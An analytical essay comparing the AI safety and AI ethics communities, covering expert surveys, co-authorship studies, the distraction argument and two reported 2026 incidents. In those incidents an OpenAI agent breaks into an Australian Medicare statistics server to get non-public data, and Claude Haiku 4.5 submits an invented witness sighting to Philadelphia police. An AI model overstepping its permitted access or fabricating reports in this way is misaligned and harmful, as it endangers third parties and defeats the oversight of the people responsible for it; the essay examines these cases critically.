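People who disagree about the source of the danger often disagree about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Participants first said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text about AI, and rated the statements again. Field found that participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with certain others. The first three rows below belong to a view of AI as a controllable tool, and the last two to a view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The right-hand columns give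 average ratings.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
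| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The two views are tendencies, and many people hold parts of both. Since 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least 20% of the participants must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

Many participants did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard of the term, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says 21% "had heard of" it, which seems to be a mistake.) For scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

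Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. The survey gives this limited support. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had only a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with believing that the risks are overstated. Participants' views barely changed after they read a passage on AI safety, such as one by Stuart Russell. One short passage is a weak test, but one would expect a larger change if not knowing the arguments were the main cause.

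The sample is another problem. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of seven, and most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

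There was also no category for ethics researchers, who do not fit either view well. They may agree that AI is a tool, but participants who held the tool view tended to want advanced AI soon, and many ethics researchers do not. Almost every statement was about what AI systems are like, and none was about who would be using them. One participant raised this in a comment, writing that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

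### Do AI companies profit from talk of extinction?

Some of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone also sell it, and many critics suspect an ulterior motive. One charge is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The other is that they help large companies shape the law, for example by requiring a licence that costs millions of dollars, which OpenAI could easily afford but a small competitor could not.

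There is some evidence for the second version. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. As a critic from the ethics community would predict, the company was willing to discuss rules for future dangers while it resisted tighter rules for a product it was already selling.

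Other evidence weakens the claim that companies warn about catastrophic risk for commercial gain. I.J. Good and Nick Bostrom wrote about uncontrollable machines before OpenAI existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about them more freely. By 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, which is odd if he wanted licences to keep competitors out. A critic could answer that he never meant his earlier licensing proposal, but in that case his warnings were not a way to obtain licences. Émile Torres, a harsh critic of these companies, attributes no more than half of their behaviour to profit.

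The charge is therefore plausible about particular companies at particular moments, but it cannot explain why people with nothing to sell have the same fear. A better test is how companies behave when their own systems do something alarming, because the danger is then embarrassing and may bring regulation they did not choose. Two incidents from 2026 allow that test.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

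Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare site, found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or set up lasting access.

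OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited 29 days before emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.

A safety researcher would probably start with the agent's behaviour. Nobody told it to break in, but access to the data helped with its task, so it looked for a way in and moved on to a second target when it couldn't get into the first. Access is useful for nearly any goal, which makes this a small example of instrumental convergence. It is a limited one, because nothing in the published account suggests that the agent hid what it did or resisted being switched off. The more worrying detail is that OpenAI took weeks to find the breach. A more capable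 agent that behaved the same way could do much greater damage in that time.

An ethics researcher would start with OpenAI, which ran an agent with reduced safeguards on the live internet and put Australians at risk without their agreement. The company knew about the breach for weeks before it told them. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was sorry and should have handled its response better. It also described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". A sceptic could fairly object that this description makes the company's mistake sound like something outside its control.

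### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more detail from Anthropic's report. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

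The message went to spam and no investigator received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and the other cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about the outcome, but if the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person who had been on that street, and the victim's family might have had false hope.

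Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This explanation fits OpenAI's agent better than it fits the false tip, because no instruction barred Claude from using the form. The false tip is more like the cleaning robot breaking the vase. A temporary worker with the same instructions would know not to invent a witness statement in a murder case.

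### Who acted, and who was responsible?

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip form |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | An OpenAI agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Who set it up | OpenAI, without its usual safeguards | Anthropic, without a rule against submitting forms |
| Who bore the harm or risk | Services Australia and the people whose health system it runs | The police, and potentially the victim's family |
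| Days until the company told them | 83 | 81 |

Both communities could accept every entry in this table. When a dog bites a child, a court can make the owner pay while a trainer tries to find out why the dog bit. Similarly, the ethics community mostly asks who is responsible for a harm and the safety community mostly asks why an AI system would cause it, and answering one question doesn't answer the other.

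The accounts do disagree about which remedy would be enough. If the companies' carelessness is the whole explanation, penalties should be enough. There is good evidence for this explanation, since either company could have prevented its incident without solving alignment, by keeping the model off the live internet. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

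But customers buy agents to book flights, fill in forms and search databases, all of which need the internet. For these products, somebody has to find out why an agent breaks into a server instead of reporting that the data is not public. Without knowing why, even a careful company could sell a dangerous agent, and a penalty would come after the damage.

The Australian government is considering a measure that combines the two views by treating the model as the one that acts and the company as responsible for what it does. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor in its direct effects but "completely unacceptable", and his government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a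 company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Courts would need the safety community's research on what works to decide which steps were reasonable.

Critics who say corporate interest drives warnings about AI also have to account for the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies published accounts that embarrassed them, and OpenAI's disclosure led to plans for regulation, which makes the disclosures hard to explain as marketing. But both were also slow to tell the people affected, and a company can believe in the danger and still put its own convenience first.

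### Concentration of power

Both communities now warn in similar words that AI could put too much power in too few hands. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues accused AI companies of "rapidly centralizing power and increasing social inequities". That year, the Future of Life Institute called the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and Hendrycks and colleagues included concentration of power in their survey of catastrophic risks.

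The two sides usually have different kinds of power in mind. An ethics researcher may mean a handful of companies that set the terms for workers, artists and public services today. A safety researcher may mean a dictator or company executive who uses very capable AI to take control of a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

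The shared worry about concentrated power makes some safety remedies harder to defend. Restrictions on downloadable models, strict security and a halt to training by everyone except a few approved laboratories would all leave the most capable AI with a small group. In a prominent safety survey, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a government frightened of terrorists might confine AI to a trusted minority and use it for intense surveillance, and that the regime could then become permanent. The ethics community also sees a government with too much control over AI as a danger.

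Anyone who proposes to restrict access to AI should therefore also say who will check the people who still have access. Independent inspectors could do part of that job, as could a rule that no executive may direct a company's most capable models alone. Ethics researchers would also want to include the workers and communities the systems affect. Safety researchers have less reason to object to that than they might think, because an ambitious executive would find outsiders harder to replace than insiders.

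## How separate is their research?

The two communities can both worry about concentrated power without reading each other's work or writing papers together. Two studies have measured how separate their research is, one by mapping who writes papers with whom and the other by checking whether papers in one field discuss the other field. Both found a wide separation, but each headline figure covers less than it seems to.

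### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three are more specialised: AIES, FAccT and SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning).

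The researchers listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept the papers that used at least one. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller used the same terms to classify papers. Those with only safety terms were labelled "pure" safety, those with only ethics terms "pure" ethics, and those with both mixed. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, so a researcher with nine papers on agents that resist shutdown and one on racial bias is a mixed author.

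| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, linking any two who had written a paper together, and measured its homophily. Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of links that join two people on the same side.

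Suppose a network has five links between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links are within a group, so homophily is 80%. Safety researchers have seven links, of which five (71%) are with each other. Ethics researchers have five, of which three (60%) are with each other. The overall figure is higher than either group's because each link between the groups is included in both groups' figures but counted only once in the total.

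In the real network, homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking two papers if they shared an author. Overall homophily in that network was 71.2%.

### The missing mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But 51% of the authors in their network are mixed, and the published percentages show that the calculation did not count them as mixed.

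The three percentages are consistent only if, out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. The safety figure is then 47 of the 64 links that involve a safety researcher, the ethics figure is 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics researcher, and the total is 83 of 100. That leaves no other kind of link. The same is true of the network of papers.

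The mixed authors must have been either left out or assigned to one side. If they were left out, the 83.1% covers links among less than half of the authors and leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide. If mixed authors had as many links as everyone else, only about a quarter of all links would remain. If they were assigned to a side, a collaboration between two people who both work on safety and ethics could count as "within safety". Either way, the figure does not show that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

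Dropping the mixed authors would also explain why the papers look less divided than the people. Someone who writes one safety paper and one ethics paper directly links the two in the network of papers, but would be dropped from the network of people as a mixed author.

Among researchers placed on a side, about five in six links stay on that side, compared with about half if pairing were random. The comparison matters because a high share can arise without any preference. In a mostly male field, for example, most men's co-authors will be men even if they pair at random. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports that same-gender collaboration in computer science was about as common as chance would predict, while White, East Asian and Indian researchers each worked with their own group more often than that.

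Of authors with a single paper, 9% are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. If authors with exactly two papers had drawn them at random from the collection, 59% would be mixed. People who publish regularly on these subjects do specialise, but much less strictly than the headline finding suggests.

Some of these papers may count as mixed only because they contain an incidental word. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness paper that mentions validation can count as mixed. A paper on explaining automated decisions can count as safety, although the ethics community has worked on that topic from the start. When Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

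The language model removed most of that noise. Two people checked 120 of its decisions about whether a paper belonged in the collection, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. They did not check the sorting into safety, ethics and mixed, which still depended on the lists.

The choice of conferences also affects who is counted. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the final papers and SaTML only 112, while a third of the collection came from language processing conferences. Many of the "safety researchers" are therefore people who study attacks on chatbots for an ordinary computer science audience, and many of the "ethics researchers" build detectors for hate speech. Some of them may not know that they belong to either community or that the two are in dispute.

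### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, then counted who was in the middle. Mathematicians use the same idea to calculate their Erdős number, the number of co-authorship steps between them and Paul Erdős.

Their abstract reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The results section instead reports on authors, with 88.1% of the shortest chains passing through the 5% who have the most co-authors. The connection sounds fragile, since a few people changing jobs could cut the fields off from each other.

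However, short chains pass through well-connected people in almost any network. To account for this, Roytburg and Miller made two kinds of artificial network. In one, they kept every link but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but reconnected the links at random.

| Share of chains through the most connected authors | Real network | Random labels | Random links |
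|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 of the best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

With random labels, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. The difference of less than two points is statistically significant but is little evidence about safety and ethics, because a small elite would dominate the chains even if the labels meant nothing. Roytburg and Miller also write that removing these elite authors damages the real network far faster than the artificial ones, but the last row shows the opposite for the top 5%.

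The distances between researchers are more informative. In this network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, so the two fields are farther apart than chance would make them. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Some of the distance between the fields therefore comes from ethics researchers being scattered among themselves.

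### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship doesn't capture contact between researchers who read each other's work carefully but never collaborate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that contact within the papers themselves, using a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to give two scores from 1 to 4 to nearly all of the 3,555 papers they studied.

Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if it discusses its positions, and 4 if the relationship between the fields is its central topic. Integration measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper scores 1 if it stays inside its own field or treats the other as an opponent, 2 if it includes both fields' topics but only in passing, 3 if it argues that their concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds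 a joint framework or method. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so there are four combinations of high or low engagement and integration.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
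| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A paper on whether a language model ranks women's CVs below men's could fall into any of four categories. It counts as disengaged if the researchers never mention loss of control. It counts as coexistence if they connect the bias to the way agents acquire bad goals but don't discuss what safety researchers think. It counts as bridging if they also work through safety researchers' arguments and use them. It counts as confrontation if they argue that worry about loss of control is a smokescreen for companies that sell biased software.

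Of the ethics and safety papers, 95.4% do not engage substantively with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to it, and most of the rest mention it only briefly.

Few papers confront the other field, and most of those that do are ethics papers (26, compared with 6 safety papers). This fits Häggström's impression that safety researchers seldom attack the work of ethics researchers. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers and 0.9% of the safety papers confront it, while similar shares (4.8% and 5.4%) build on it. With only 6 confrontational safety papers, the exact ratio means little.

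### Where the fields meet

The few papers that engage with the other field often concern which values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. The pattern is similar for methods of teaching a model what people want. Bridging papers apply these methods to ethical questions, while confrontational papers object that people's values conflict too much for developers to combine them into one target.

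Engineering work is almost absent from the papers in which the two communities engage with each other. A fifth of the disengaged papers concern robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when somebody attacks it or conditions change, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones do.

Doubt about what evaluations prove is the most widely shared theme. Among the 163 papers outside disengagement, it appears in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. In an ethics paper, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. In a safety paper, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are tools meant to detect from a model's internal workings whether it takes a sentence to be true. They found that a probe might be detecting the word "not" instead. Both teams question whether a test measures what it is supposed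 to measure, and a shared standard for answering that would help anyone who relies on such tests.

The fields can also hinder each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. A safety researcher who measured only toxicity would miss this bias and report a success.

Even these 163 papers rarely rejected a risk or remedy outright. A second language model recorded 1,254 instances of a paper discussing one, and the authors contested it in 1.4% of them. Nobody checked these codings against independent human judgement, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the two communities disagree less in their papers than in public.

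### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the main scores by marking 272 papers themselves, including the 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement between their scores and the model's was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is moderate at best. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the earlier figures are the fairer test because the model's reasons had not yet influenced the human scores.

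The sample of 100 is also small. Each paper the model wrongly classified as disengagement would represent about 34 in the full set, so three such mistakes would mean roughly 100 overlooked papers, which is many compared with the 163 it found. Disengagement would still be above 90%, so the main result is reliable, but comparisons between the rare modes are not.

The names of the modes imply more than the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tension between the fields, but they measure it as two low scores. Researchers who write about face recognition without mentioning superintelligence aren't refusing anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexistence as an appearance of unity without real integration, yet a paper needs a high integration score to be classed as coexistence. That group would include work by researchers who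 built a joint method and ignored the dispute, which might be the most useful cooperation of all. Together, coexistence and bridging account for 131 papers that combine the fields' concerns, about 4% of the total.

Both studies also miss the places where much of the argument happens. Neither covers LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where the safety community does a lot of its thinking, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints as well. The worst exchanges took place in open letters, newspapers and social media posts, so the count of 32 confrontational papers is a poor measure of how hostile people are. The studies would miss friendly exchanges on forums too.

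### Division or ordinary specialisation?

Most researchers don't discuss most other research. Someone who studies asthma has no reason to discuss broken bones, so their silence isn't a sign of a divide. The 95.4% figure would be evidence of a divide only if it were much lower for neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well.

Neither study includes such a comparison. Random labels show how often people would collaborate if subject made no difference, but it always makes some. A better test would apply Roytburg and Miller's method to other pairs of fields, such as privacy and fairness research, or computer vision and language processing. If about 83% of links in those pairs also stayed within one field, specialisation would be enough to explain the result, but if only 60% did, something else would be separating safety and ethics.

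*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 safety papers, which the students chose partly from forums and reading lists. Over 95% of these people belong to one connected network. The students want to add a comparison, perhaps with blockchain research, to learn whether this structure is unusual. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are fairly insular despite publishing a lot.

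Part of the gap between safety and ethics research may be a gap between companies and universities. In *Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management*, Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2010) studied 9,325 papers by British business researchers. They found strong support for the idea that researchers choose collaborators at the same institution or nearby, but only partial support for the idea that they choose collaborators in their own specialty. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual. That is plausible given how separately the two communities grew up, but their network records co-authorship and key terms, not employers. Comparing safety and ethics researchers at the same university would test their conclusion.

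*Meet me in the middle* (2017) tracked collaboration between East and West German researchers from 1985 to 2014, comparing the number of joint papers with the number expected from each region's output. A similar yearly count for safety and ethics would show whether joint papers became rarer after the pause letter of March 2023. Specialisation alone would not predict a sudden drop that year.

One finding suggests that specialisation doesn't fully explain the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it dealt with, using categories from both fields. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories in ethics papers and 28% in safety papers came from the other field's list. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, for example. Specialisation doesn't explain why a researcher on that topic would ignore the other field's results, and doing so may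 mean spending a year rediscovering something. One person assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, so the percentages are approximate. A count of how often researchers on shared topics cite each other would be much better evidence of a divide than a general lack of engagement between the fields.

### A joint association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to bring the two fields together in one organization. It became a non-profit in November 2024, with Stuart Russell as its president, and now has more than 2,000 members, according to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. Its first conference took place in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit there, and ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to CAIP's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The second brought more than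 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO House in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

In July 2026 IASEAI published 58 papers from that conference, including Roytburg and Miller's. One proposes an international agreement against building superintelligence too soon, another tests whether frontier models can act stealthily, and others examine bias in images and text or compare AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Very few earlier venues would have published work on all four topics.

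Some of the association's money comes from one side of the old dispute. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, listed a $1.85 million grant to the association in February 2025 and another of $1.95 million in July 2026. Ethics researchers who distrust the institute may see that as a reason to stay away, although Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

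Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. That is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by compartmentalized coexistence. Scoring the 58 papers on their two scales would show whether the association has moved beyond that.

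## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Many critics of the safety community make the distraction argument, which is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Crawford made the charge in 2016, and it became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. That June an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. In October Joy Buolamwini warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

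The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is causal, so evidence could support or refute it. In 2023, most people on each side of the question did not offer any.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
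- Technology executives come to dominate public debate about AI policy, while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders aim their proposed laws at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks down. Companies also worry a lot about present embarrassments. When Gemini produced biased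 and historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data, for example, is a good use of money for someone worried about present harms but may do nothing to stop a machine that resists shutdown. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.

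Their verdict seems right about investment. On the other effects, they make the argument too easy to defeat, because it doesn't depend on all four. If political leaders did neglect present harms because of extinction talk, the argument would succeed even if investment played no part. A company can also apologise for a bad product and still prefer that lawmakers discuss the distant future, as OpenAI seemed to in 2022 and 2023.

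Talk of extinction might draw public concern, media coverage, money or law-making away from present harms, but it need not affect all four in the same way. A minister could drop bias from an agency's work while the public worried about it as much as ever.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

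Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how capable AI is of causing the outcome), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened).

As expected, the extinction headlines increased worry about extinction, raising the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of present harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

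| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

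The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are upward, and only the first is clearly more than chance. The one fall is what the distraction argument predicts. After reading that AI might destroy humanity, people in the second experiment thought that harms such as bias and job losses would matter less if they happened, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which found no fall, deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one. Given its figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales is unlikely.

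Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In every group they rated those harms as likelier than existential ones.

### What five headlines cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions once, right after participants had read for a minute or two. Someone who reads about extinction every week for three years might react differently. The participants also could not choose what to read, whereas a newspaper reader who clicks on a story about killer machines may skip the one about benefit claimants. Participants could rate everything highly, but a budget forces people to choose. The first two experiments included rankings, which also force a choice, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

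Participants also rated existential and present risks as having about the same impact if they occurred. Few people can have meant that literally, so the ten-point scale probably hides large differences in how serious people think these outcomes are.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments support that claim. But they tested only whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and some safety researchers fear the reverse, that popular causes will draw attention from extinction risk.

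Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had not supported the second worry either.

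Extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would move people to act. They had 1,063 respondents, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The study didn't test whether talk of extinction displaces other concerns, but a message that moves so few people is unlikely to push jobs out of the public's mind. The same reasoning doesn't apply to officials and donors, because there are far fewer of them and they hear different things.

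### Searches, coverage and bills in 2023

To assess attention outside the laboratory, Swoboda and colleagues rely on evidence that Grunewald collected in late 2023. If talk of extinction drew attention from present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen, or at least stalled, after extinction became front-page news that spring.

Talk of extinction mostly didn't draw attention from present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher afterwards than before, and well-known critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast as they had earlier. Grunewald also estimated how searches for each subject moved with searches for existential risk, allowing for general interest in AI. For most subjects the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The clearest decline was for copyright. A rise of one standard deviation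 in searches for existential risk, roughly a typical swing, went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and an increase of 0.4 in searches for Bender.

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, rightly called this weak evidence. The estimate assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. But the pause letter plainly affected both, because it set off a public quarrel in which Bender was a leading voice. People who looked her up that spring may have wanted to read about the quarrel rather than about bias. Searches for present harms could also have risen less than they would have without the extinction story.

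None of this measures newspaper coverage. Counting articles that mention extinction would not be enough, since many of them attacked the idea. For example, *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" a week after the editorial appeared. A useful count would measure how much of each newspaper's AI coverage went to bias, surveillance and labour abuse before and after March 2023.

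The evidence on law-making is better. President Biden's executive order on AI, the main American AI policy of that year, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most capable models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference, although introducing a bill is easy. The Bletchley summit, which focused on misuse and loss of control, is the counterexample. Grunewald replies that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits leave out littering.

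President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, removing its civil rights protections along with its provisions on frontier models. People who had cited the order as proof that the two agendas could coexist then had to explain why both sets of provisions were gone.

### Did the money move?

Two of the main American funders of ethics organisations raised their grants after extinction became news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much a year. Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League another $500,000 in 2023, although it may have decided on that before the spring of that year.

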